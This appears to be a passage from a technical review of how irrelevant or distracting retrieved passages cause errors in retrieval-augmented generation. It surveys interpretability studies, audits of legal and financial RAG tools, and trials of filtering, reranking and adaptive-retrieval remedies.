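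To find a smaller set of heads to target, they scored each head by how much it attended to the irrelevant text and how much its contribution to the right answer fell. The heads with the highest scores, which they call intrusion heads, lie mostly in the last third of the layers. The information these heads take from the added sentence increases support for "Computers" and similar words but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support because the heads now contribute less information from the question.

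The size of this loss differed greatly between models. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, a set of twenty intrusion heads moved about a quarter of their attention to the added sentence, and their direct contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrusion heads moved only 9% of their attention, mostly from the marker at the start of the prompt, and their direct contribution fell by 0.06. Llama's total loss was 1.45, so most of it must come from something other than the direct contribution of these heads.

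### Two interventions and their costs

Kukreja and colleagues then tried to correct the effects of irrelevant text in four models with about seven billion parameters each. They used two sets of school maths problems with irrelevant statements added, and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, with irrelevant paragraphs added to the evidence.

In the first intervention, they replaced the state at the last position, late in the model, with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. In the second, they used masking to stop about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from attending to the context from the last position. This recovered 57% on average. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA with eight irrelevant paragraphs.

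| Model | Evidence only | Irrelevant paragraphs added | With the final state replaced | With ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 18% | 62% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 24% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 22% | 52% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 18% | 42% | 38% |

Replacing the state requires a second run on a clean prompt, and a system that could produce the clean prompt would not need the repair. The replacement also happened at layer 30 of 32 in Llama, where the next token is nearly determined, so a high recovery rate is unsurprising.

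Masking needs no clean run, but someone has to select the heads for each model and mark which part of the prompt is context. The mask covers useful and useless context alike. Masking did little harm when the prompt held only a helpful sentence. But when the prompt held both helpful and irrelevant text, as RAG prompts usually do, masking twenty intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

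The 57% average recovery is also uncertain. For PubMedQA, the main results give a recovery of 63.3%, but a comparison in the appendix gives 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. On HotpotQA with four irrelevant paragraphs, Llama lost 24 points and the mask recovered none of them. On the simple factual prompts, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only about 0.01. The large gains on longer prompts may therefore come partly from something other than the mechanism the researchers traced.

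The researchers ran most of these tests on small base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The prompts used to trace the pathway were short, and the added sentences did not come from a retriever. By default, the researchers used whichever sentence most harmed the model's answer to each question, though randomly chosen sentences produced the same pattern. The experiments also measure support for the right answer, so they give only indirect evidence about why a model confidently gives a particular wrong one.

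### Why a related sentence can help

The sentence about Paris raised the logit of "Berlin", partly because it showed what kind of answer was wanted. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the fragment "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language came first, the model switched to "Spanish". Related passages usually do harm in question answering. They have less to add there, because a user's question to a RAG system usually makes the kind of answer clear already.

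The right answer's logit can also rise while its lead shrinks. Niu and colleagues found that a word's logit rises when the word appears in the prompt, even if it was chosen at random, an effect they call contextual entrainment. In their test on capital cities, a sentence about another country's capital raised the right answer's logit from 19.5 to 20.7 but raised the other capital's from 8.8 to 13.0, so the lead fell from 10.8 to 7.7. The right answer still ranked first every time, so entrainment alone didn't cause errors there. The heads that produce entrainment also seem to be different from the intrusion heads. Kukreja and colleagues found no overlap between their top twenty intrusion heads in Llama and the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had identified for capital cities.

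The benefit can disappear when models have to answer a full question. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a true sentence such as "Paris is part of France." before questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" Average accuracy across six models fell from 74.1% to 55.9%. The base version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6%, perhaps because it continued the text instead of answering. Of the three instruction-tuned models, which are closer to those in real systems, two lost 6.6 and 6.2 points and one gained 0.6.

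A retrieved distractor can do more harm than the sentence about Paris because it may contain a competing answer to the question, as the passage about the later *One Piece* dub did. Using a larger model may not prevent this. Liu and Chu found that larger models were less likely to repeat a true sentence about something else, but slightly more likely to repeat a false one about the subject of the question.

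### From unrelated text to a specific wrong answer

In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong answers that models give when irrelevant text is added. A base model completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". When the researchers put a sentence about the Honda Civic first, it answered "Japanese". They argue that the model identifies the type of answer required, a language, but takes the country from the sentence about the car.

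In one study, researchers paired 27,600 factual prompts with unrelated sentences. Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. Most of the changes therefore had no net effect on accuracy, for example because one wrong answer replaced another. Among 500 candidate answers that entered the model's top three only after the sentence was added, 71% were the right type of answer and drew on a recognisable feature of the added text.

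They found two competing sets of heads inside the models, one carrying information from the question and the other from the added sentence. Switching off important heads in the second set could change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French". This explains hallucination more directly than a falling logit does, because it shows where the wrong answer comes from. But the models had no option to abstain, and the added sentences were unrelated to the questions.

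### When the model neglects the right passage

Parametric knowledge can also override a good passage. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant, but Llama-2-7B-chat's answer contradicted it or went beyond it. People had marked the hallucinations in these answers.

The researchers measured how closely each answer matched the text that the attention heads had focused on, and how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's predicted next word. In hallucinated answers, the match was weaker for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads. The main problem was apparently that these heads found information in the passage, but the model lost it before writing the answer. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying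 the late feed-forward layers reduced the likelihood of correct answers more than doing the same to other parts of the model.

Whether copying helps or harms therefore depends on whether the passage is right. *ReDeEP* describes a model that copies too little, and *Stochastic Chameleons* describes one that takes too much from its context. *LUMINA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, builds on the idea that models rely too much on parametric knowledge, while *InterpDetect* (2025) also notes the opposite bias, towards retrieved text. Strengthening all copying would probably reduce the errors that come from using the context too little and increase those that come from using it too much.

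### Passages from a real retriever

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) used larger models and retrieved passages. GPT-5 sorted these passages into relevant and distracting ones, and the random passages came from other questions. The table shows how the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B answered trivia questions with one passage in the prompt. "Known" questions are those it answered correctly without a passage.

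| Questions | Passage | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Known | Distracting | 8.5% | 61.8% | 29.7% |
| Known | Random | 1.7% | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| Unknown | Relevant | 65.2% | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| Unknown | Distracting | 0.7% | 74.2% | 25.1% |
| Unknown | Random | 0.0% | 98.1% | 1.9% |

A random passage made the model abstain almost every time, while a distractor led it to a wrong answer on nearly 30% of the questions it could answer unaided. The model's internal states at the last position suggest why. In Llama4-17B, the states for prompts with random passages had separated from the others by layer 23, but those for prompts with relevant passages and distractors remained hard to tell apart until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. A model can detect a change of subject fairly early, but has much more difficulty detecting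 that a passage on the right subject lacks the answer.

In the last layers, the states for prompts with a relevant passage moved close to those for prompts with no passage. Yeh and Li conclude that parametric knowledge dominates there and limits the effect of retrieval on unknown questions. But a relevant passage raised accuracy on those questions from zero to 65.2%, which suggests a larger effect. Yeh and Li compared the states mainly in two-dimensional plots, which can hide small differences that affect the answer.

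The same caution applies to their finding that one relevant passage stabilizes the model. When they added three distractors to that passage, Gemma's state hardly moved in the plots, but its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.6% on known questions and from 65.2% to 57.1% on unknown ones.

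## Errors found in deployed systems and audits

In an experiment, the researcher decides which passages go into the prompt. An auditor starts from finished answers, picks out the faulty ones and works back to a cause. Auditors can therefore study commercial products whose searches outsiders can't change, and estimate how often errors occur. But they see each answer only with the passages the search returned, so an audit can't show whether the model would have answered correctly without a distractor.

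### Legal research tools

The best-known audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), tested three tools that find and summarize the law for lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. It compared these tools with GPT-4 without retrieval. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

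The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 22 rested on a mistaken idea of the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the test so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. They ran the test between March and May 2024.

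They graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citations. A fourth person, who saw only the written criteria, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

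| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left most questions without a complete answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. One false claim was enough to count an answer as hallucinated, so length probably explains part of Westlaw's higher rate.

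With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five points for a rate of 17% and six or seven for a rate of 33%. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they do not present these rates as estimates for everyday use.

### How often the search was to blame

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and judge what had contributed to the error. An error could have several causes.

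| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives the share of all questions affected. Poor retrieval contributed to hallucinated answers on a similar share of questions in all three tools, about 8% for Lexis+ AI, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Ask Practical Law AI. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Westlaw's higher hallucination rate came mainly from misreading documents that often seemed relevant.

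Several of the retrieval failures involved typical distractors. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence. Lexis+ AI also named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. In the preprint of the study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) suggest that the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

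A retrieved source may not apply because it comes from the wrong court, concerns the wrong statute, or has been overruled. Such a document can closely match the question and correctly state what the law used to be, so its similarity score gives little warning. Retrieving the right text does not always prevent errors, however. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard still governs abortion cases and cited three articles that all discuss the ruling that ended it.

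The tools don't show which parts of a document reach the model. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, the model may never have received the right rule, or may have received it and not used it. The auditors therefore could not tell whether such an answer belonged to *w*<sub>miss</sub> or *w*<sub>hit</sub> in the error budget.

### The vendors' replies

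Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results appeared. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal testing showed an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did, or the company may have graded less strictly, but nobody can tell which without seeing its questions and grading rules.

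Jeff Pfeifer, a chief product officer at LexisNexis, told the news site Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis wrote that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". An answer that links to a real case meets that standard even if the case doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues count such an answer as hallucinated, so the two sides were partly measuring different things.

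*"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX, advises caution in reading the study today because the products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. The article also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Westlaw tool, apparently used after August 2025. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate or to establish that irrelevant passages caused the errors.

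### Distractors in answers about company filings

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count distractors as a separate category of error. With the help of language models, they wrote 7,500 questions from 2,472 filings by 43 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. To test whole RAG systems, they had four models answer 500 questions of each type from the top five passages of several searches.

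They sorted retrieval errors by the position of the gold passages:

- Missing evidence: the search returned no gold passage.
- Sorting failure: it returned a gold passage, but ranked it below third place.
- Distractor evidence: a gold passage was in the top three, but gold passages made up no more than 20% of the top five.

For questions about one company over several years, distractor evidence accounted for 4.96% and sorting failure for 7.64%. For comparisons between companies, missing evidence accounted for 75.44%. Jiang and colleagues report these figures by type of question, not by model, and do not say whether the percentages are of all questions or only of wrong answers.

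The 4.96% figure is a poor measure of how often distractors mislead a model. Among five passages, 20% is one passage, so the rule requires one gold passage in the top three and four other passages. A question that needs only one passage meets the rule whenever that passage ranks in the top three, even if the other four are harmless. A question that needs three passages meets it only when two are missing, so the model may fail for lack of evidence. When no gold passage is retrieved, any error caused by a distractor counts as missing evidence.

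The grades for the single-passage questions are more informative. The table shows GPT-5's results with four of the searches. The hit rates come from all 2,500 single-passage questions, and the grades come from the sample of 500.

| Search | Hit rate at 5 | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Off-topic or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, reranked | 39.8% | 21.6% | 30.4% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
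| Finance embeddings | 20.2% | 25.0% | 32.8% | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Finance embeddings, reranked | 32.8% | 26.2% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Keywords and embeddings combined, reranked | 20.3% | 8.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 71.2% |

The second and fourth searches had almost the same hit rate and, with one gold passage per question, the same precision of about 4%. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers four times as often with the second, possibly because the embedding search returned passages that seemed to answer the question, while the combined search returned text that the model could not use. This explanation can't be confirmed from the last column, which counts refusals together with irrelevant replies and technical failures.

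When Jiang and colleagues gave the gold passage directly to a version of GPT-5 with web search, it was wrong on 15.4% of the single-passage questions. They conclude that the main weakness was that the search failed to find the evidence, which fits the low hit rates.

### Errors by stage of the system

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into 16 types across four stages: cutting documents into passages, retrieval, reranking and generation. The researchers built a typical RAG system and ran it on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. A language model judged 832 of the answers incorrect, then classified each error ten times. The researchers recorded the most frequent type as the main one and, where the ten results differed, also recorded the second most frequent.

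| Error type | Main type | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Search missed relevant passages | 229 | 27 |
| Cut between passages removed needed context | 207 | 32 |
| Model misinterpreted a passage | 178 | 42 |
| Reranker dropped a relevant passage | 53 | 5 |
| Model invented content | 34 | 37 |
| Retrieved passages only loosely related | 33 | 107 |
| Passages too long, with mixed topics | 32 | 92 |
| Reranker passed on irrelevant passages ("low precision") | 6 | 21 |
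| All 16 types | 832 | 444 |

The error types loosely related passages, mixed topics and low precision all involve irrelevant text. Together they were the main type for only 71 errors, or 8.5%, but they were the runner-up for 220 of the 444 errors that had one. Leung and colleagues read this as a sign that loosely related passages mostly occur alongside another error. The runner-up count may also reflect the classifier's uncertainty, since an error has a runner-up only if the classifier's ten results disagreed.

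In the example of low precision, the question is which stock exchange the company Retail Emporium trades on, and the documents don't contain the answer. Irrelevant passages that mention New York rank highly, and the model answers "The New York Stock Exchange".

The six cases of low precision are weak evidence of how often distractors cause errors, because the classifier first checks whether the model received enough of the relevant passages. If so, it attributes the error to generation and does not examine the reranker. An answer that went wrong because a distractor appeared beside the right passage would therefore probably count as a misinterpretation, the third most common type of error.

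The 832 errors also include needless abstentions, so the total measures inaccuracy rather than hallucination. In one example, the system replied that a travel company's new platform "is not specified" because the sentence describing it had been cut off.

Leung and colleagues used the results to improve their system. They split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, and errors fell from 832 to 534. But cases of invented content rose from 34 to 53, and misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164. Because they made both changes at once, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra passages.

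### Tracing each wrong claim to a passage

A long answer can be partly right, so one label for the whole answer hides a lot. RAGChecker, the tool by Ru and colleagues described earlier, therefore uses a language model to split the answer into claims and check each one. A claim counts as wrong if the reference answer does not support it. Ru and colleagues divide noise sensitivity into two parts, depending on which kind of passage supports the wrong claim. For an answer with *n* claims:

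- Relevant noise sensitivity = wrong claims supported by a relevant passage / *n*
- Irrelevant noise sensitivity = wrong claims supported only by irrelevant passages / *n*

Suppose the reference answer to the parental-leave question is "14 weeks", and a system gives an answer with four claims.

| Claim in the answer | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave lasts 14 weeks. | Reference answer | Correct |
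| Parents may take it in two parts. | Staff handbook, a relevant passage | Relevant noise sensitivity |
| They must give eight weeks' notice. | Passage on how to apply, irrelevant | Irrelevant noise sensitivity |
| The leave is unpaid. | None | Hallucination |

Each of the three kinds of error accounts for 25% of the claims. But the claims about notice and about taking leave in two parts may both be true, and count as wrong only because the short reference answer omits them. Noise sensitivity therefore penalizes unnecessary detail as well as errors, and is most meaningful when the reference answers are complete.

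Claim tracing can also miss a real distraction. If the model confuses the notice period with the leave and answers "eight weeks", no passage supports that claim, because the text gives eight weeks only as the notice period. A strict checker will record a hallucination even though the irrelevant passage probably caused the error. It would probably classify the wrong *One Piece* date the same way. Claim tracing therefore detects distractors best when the model copies their statements faithfully, as GPT-4o did when it repeated decoy values. Even when a passage supports a claim, the model may have learned it in training instead.

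Ru and colleagues found that wrong claims came more often from relevant passages than from irrelevant ones. A passage that contains the answer usually contains other statements, and models tend to rely on all of it. Removing irrelevant passages can't prevent these errors, and retrieval precision doesn't measure them.

### How reliable the graders are

Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand because they did not trust language models to judge whether a legal source supports a claim. The other audits needed automatic graders for thousands of answers. These graders are much better at detecting wrong answers than at identifying why they are wrong.

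In a check by Leung and colleagues, people confirmed that 377 of 406 answers (92.9%) that the automatic grader had marked incorrect were wrong. They did not check answers it had marked correct, so the test doesn't measure how many errors it missed. For the 377 confirmed errors, the automatic classifier's labels matched the human labels for the responsible stage 57.8% of the time and for the exact error type 40.3% of the time. The classifier attributed 122 of these errors to generation and 127 to retrieval, while people attributed 93 to generation and 161 to retrieval. An engineer who relied on the automatic results might put too much effort into the language model and too little into the search.

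Jiang and colleagues combined three language models as judges and reported 89% to 90% agreement with human graders. They chose the judges' weights to maximize that agreement, so it may be lower on new answers. GPT-5 had 74% of the weight for two of the three question types and was also one of the models being tested. The researchers counted every cause of error that any judge named, which probably inflates the counts. Graders that don't see a reference answer have a harder task, and Brabant found that their scores for faithfulness and hallucination correlated only weakly with human ratings.

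Misclassification matters most for rare causes. Suppose that distractors caused 40 of 800 errors, and that a classifier recognizes 60% of these but wrongly attributes 5% of the other 760 to distractors. It will attribute 62 errors to distractors, only 24 of them correctly. The reported share will be 7.8% instead of 5%, even though the classifier was right about whether distractors were the cause for 93% of the errors.

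## Trials of methods that remove or resist distractors

A trial can remove the distractors, rerun the same questions and count the remaining errors, whereas an audit can only estimate how many errors the distractors caused. A fall in wrong answers does not by itself show that a remedy works, because a system that refuses every question gives no wrong answers. The fall has to be weighed against changes in correct answers and abstentions, and against any loss in hit rate.

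### The best possible selection

Trappolini and colleagues tested what perfect filtering would achieve. For each of 1,000 questions from each of their five datasets, they fetched the 25 highest-ranked passages and chose five of them in two ways. Both put the relevant passages first. One filled the remaining places with the irrelevant passages that the search had ranked highest, and the other used the irrelevant passages with the lowest distracting effect.

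For 87% of the questions, at least one of the 25 passages was relevant, so both selections had a hit rate of 87%. A perfect model would have answered those questions correctly and abstained on the other 13%.

| Model | Highest-ranked fillers: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Least distracting fillers: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.6% | 13.4% | 15.0% | 72.9% | 19.0% | 8.2% |
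| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 75.1% | 20.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% | 80.2% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.2% | 7.6% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.2% | 10.5% | 13.3% | 76.9% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.1% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 73.5% | 21.8% | 4.8% |

Wrong answers fell by 40% to 68%, while correct answers rose by less than two percentage points. On average, about three quarters of the avoided errors became abstentions, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the benefit. With a penalty of four points for each wrong answer, the average score of Llama-3.3-70B rises from 0.40 to 0.68.

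Part of the gain may come from better relevant passages, because when a question had more than five, the second selection also favoured those from which the model answered most readily. The models also became somewhat too cautious. Llama-3.3-70B abstained on 16.7% of the questions, so it refused to answer at least 3.7% of them despite having a relevant passage in the prompt.

A live system can't select passages this way, because Trappolini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet decide which passages were relevant by comparing each one with the reference answer, which a live system doesn't have. A live system can measure the model's probability of answering from a passage, but that doesn't distinguish relevant passages from distractors. The model could have a 0.95 probability of answering from either the staff handbook that gives the length of parental leave or the notice that mentions eight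 weeks. Without labels, a system can safely drop only the passages that the model would not answer from, and these do the least harm.

In the same trial, the researchers also chose five passages by their eRAG labels, which sometimes placed an irrelevant passage above a relevant one. Between 71% and 77% of the prompts then contained a relevant passage, depending on the model. Correct answers fell to between 60.5% and 66.6%, and every model gave more wrong answers than with the highest-ranked fillers. A filter that removes relevant passages can therefore increase wrong answers as well as refusals.

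### Similarity thresholds

The simplest practical filter is a minimum similarity score. Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, tested several minimums in a chatbot built by the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy. For each setting, they ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on 2,606 questions from CRAG, a mixed set of factual questions.

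| Minimum score | Accuracy | Change relative to 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (original setting) | 23.75% | – |
| 0.68 | No significant change | – |
| 0.78 | about 24.2% | +1.7% |
| 0.88 | about 6.8% | −71.3% |

The best setting, 0.78, was the average similarity score in a sample of 100 questions. It raised accuracy by less than half a point but cut energy use by a fifth, so much of the text the model had been given was useless. At 0.88, the filter probably removed most of the relevant passages along with the irrelevant ones.

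Guo and colleagues were studying energy use and did not report hit rates or wrong answers. The collapse in accuracy at the 0.88 threshold could therefore come mainly from refusals, which waste the user's time, or from guesses based on parametric knowledge, which could do more harm. Their results also show that a threshold doesn't transfer from one embedding model to another. The 0.78 threshold and a smaller embedding model each raised accuracy by 1.7% when used alone, but combining them did not improve it.

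Thresholds are also hard to set because a passage can resemble a question without answering it. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested how well scores separate successful searches from failed ones on questions that require reasoning. The score of the top passage reached 0.583, where 0.5 is chance, and a measure based on the gap between scores reached 0.724.

In *GuidedRAG*, Jansen op de Haar, Stähle and Gatti (2026) searched a collection built from 300 Wikipedia articles about the Roman Empire. A seemingly sensible minimum score of 0.83 kept most of the passages found for answerable questions, but also 19% to 28% of those found for 540 questions about things the collection did not cover. The trial tested only the search, so it doesn't show how often a model would have answered from the remaining passages. It also tested missing subjects, which are easier to detect than a single missing fact.

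Their own remedy is to narrow the collection before the search, for example to passages tagged with the entity "Rome". This raised the hit rate, with the top five passages holding the answer for 68.2% of 600 factual questions, compared with 59.7% for an ordinary search. But the researchers supplied the correct entity for each question. When software picked the entity, it was right 27% to 57% of the time, depending on the method. Narrowing by entity also wouldn't remove a distractor like the one about the later *One Piece* dub, because that passage is about the right series.

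### A different *k* for each question

A fixed *k* gives a simple lookup the same amount of text as a question that needs ten documents. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval*, describe a method that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses in its assistant for software developers. The system fetches 40 candidates, groups them by their distance from the question, and looks for the boundary between groups at which to stop. If a new group begins at rank *i* of *N* candidates, after a jump in distance of *g*<sub>i</sub>, the boundary's score is:

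score<sub>i</sub> = *g*<sub>i</sub> / *g*<sub>max</sub> + *i* / *N*

Here *g*<sub>max</sub> is the largest jump at any boundary. The system keeps every passage above the boundary with the highest score. The second term makes the system less likely to stop too early. Suppose, for ten candidates, that distance jumps by 0.30 at rank 4 and by 0.24 at rank 8. The scores are 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the system keeps seven passages.

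The method lowered the hit rate more on questions where the search was already weaker. The researchers used two sets of 300 questions, and each question had one correct document. On the clearly worded set, the method kept an average of 2.1 passages and had a hit rate of 98%, compared with 100% for a fixed ten passages. On the paraphrased set, it kept an average of 3.5 passages and had a hit rate of 69%, compared with 87% for a fixed ten.

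Xu and colleagues then replayed 1,400 real user questions. An automatic grader marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything the retrieved text did not support.

| Passages | Average number | Answer relevancy | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 16 | 16.0 | 0.87 | 16% |
| Fixed 40 | 40.0 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Chosen per question | 15.6 | 0.89 | 10% |

Cutting from 40 passages to 16 for every question made hallucination worse, probably because the shorter prompts more often lacked what the model needed. Varying the number by question gave the lowest rate with the same average amount of text. It led to hallucinations on about 28 fewer questions than using 40 passages did, a difference not far outside what chance could produce. The researchers did not count abstentions, so some of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions.

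In one case, a user typed "fetching recurring buys". Given 40 passages, the assistant replied that an older programming interface "no longer supports recurring buys", although it never had. Given the smaller selection, the assistant correctly reported that Coinbase had retired the interface in 2023 and that the interface had not supported recurring buys.

Xia, Yamangil and Wang (2026), in *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems*, choose *k* before the search runs. Their system answers questions about personal injury cases. They sorted 6,820 past questions into 80 groups of similar intent and had a language model grade the relevance of every page for 21 questions from each group. For each of these questions, they found the depth at which nDCG stopped improving. A group's *k* is the average of these depths plus two standard deviations, up to a limit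 of 100. Questions with words such as "all" or "every" always get the maximum.

In a live test against the normal setting, Xia and colleagues' method raised F1, their measure of quality, by 36.64% and the number of tokens by 51.19%. Overall, the system did better by reading more text. A question such as "List all treatments with dates and providers" needs many pages, and a fixed *k* had been cutting some of them off. On simple questions, the method used fewer tokens than a fixed *k* of 50 with no loss of quality. The trial is good evidence for matching retrieval depth to the question, but it provides little evidence about distractors because it did not count wrong answers.

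### Rerankers and passage filters

A reranker can remove distractors only if it ranks them below the cut-off. The averages in *DeclineCraft* suggest that reranking does not help when the answer is missing. Across 12 models given five passages each, reranking lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 52.5%, and query rewriting with reranking lowered it to 49.8%. Few of the differences for individual models were significant. Across the eight models tested at every depth, doubling *k* from five passages to ten also lowered correct abstention, from 52.4% to 49.9%, while raising accuracy from 70.4% to 72.2%.

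How well a reranker works also depends on how it judges relevance. When Guo and colleagues used a keyword-based reranker to reduce the number of passages, accuracy fell by 11% (about 2.6 points). They suspect that it discarded passages the model needed. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger reranker, which reads the question and passage together, helped. Their system answers staff questions at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. When they removed the reranker and let the language model score relevance instead, the recall of essential facts in the answers fell by 32.8%. They had only 50 test questions, but the drop was far larger than chance would explain. Lower recall means that the answers left out more essential facts, but it doesn't show whether they also contained more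 false statements.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) does count wrong answers. A small classifier reads the question with all five passages and judges whether any of them is misleading. If so, the system abstains without running the language model. Otherwise, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to abstain when evidence is missing writes the answer. The paper compares this system with DTA-chatQA, a single model trained to abstain, on 491 medical cases. In 116 cases, the passages included the answer and nothing misleading. In 216, they included both the answer and a misleading passage, and in the other 159 they did not include the answer. The table's figures for correct answers and needless abstentions are calculated from the shares reported in the paper.

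| System | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA-chatQA | 54 | 108 | 10 | 319 |
| Sieve and Sage | 46 | 289 | 16 | 140 |

The system avoided 179 wrong answers and lost eight correct ones. That is a very good result, but the scoring exaggerates it. The counts add up only if every answer to a case with a misleading passage is scored as wrong, even a true answer taken from the good passage beside it. The filter loses the hit in all of those cases, and the scoring counts this as a success.

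Won and colleagues also tested an alternative to abstaining. When the classifier flagged a question, the system removed each of the five passages in turn, rechecked the remaining four, and answered from a set that passed. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 86.7% on 113 flagged questions from one dataset and from 38.0% to 94.3% on 71 from another, so the system correctly answered most of the questions that abstaining would have left unanswered. Handing the flagged questions to another agent raised accuracy less, to 71.6% and 77.4%.

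The misleading passages were artificial. Software took a sentence with the right answer, then either swapped in a wrong name, negated the statement or moved it to another subject, and expanded the result to the length of a normal document. The classifier learned only from passages with swapped names but also caught the other two kinds, so it seems to detect disagreement between passages. It might therefore miss the many natural distractors that don't contradict anything. The two *One Piece* dates, for example, are both true. Adapting the classifier to a specialist field also took up to 200 labelled examples.

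### Training on hard distractors

Developers can train the model to cope with distractors instead of removing them from the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question. They built three versions of the training set. Two used the top five search results, one with a reranker and one without. In the third, half of the prompts held one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages they could find or generate, and the other half held five highly distracting passages and no relevant one.

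The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on new test questions, a third of which came with passages chosen to be as distracting as possible.

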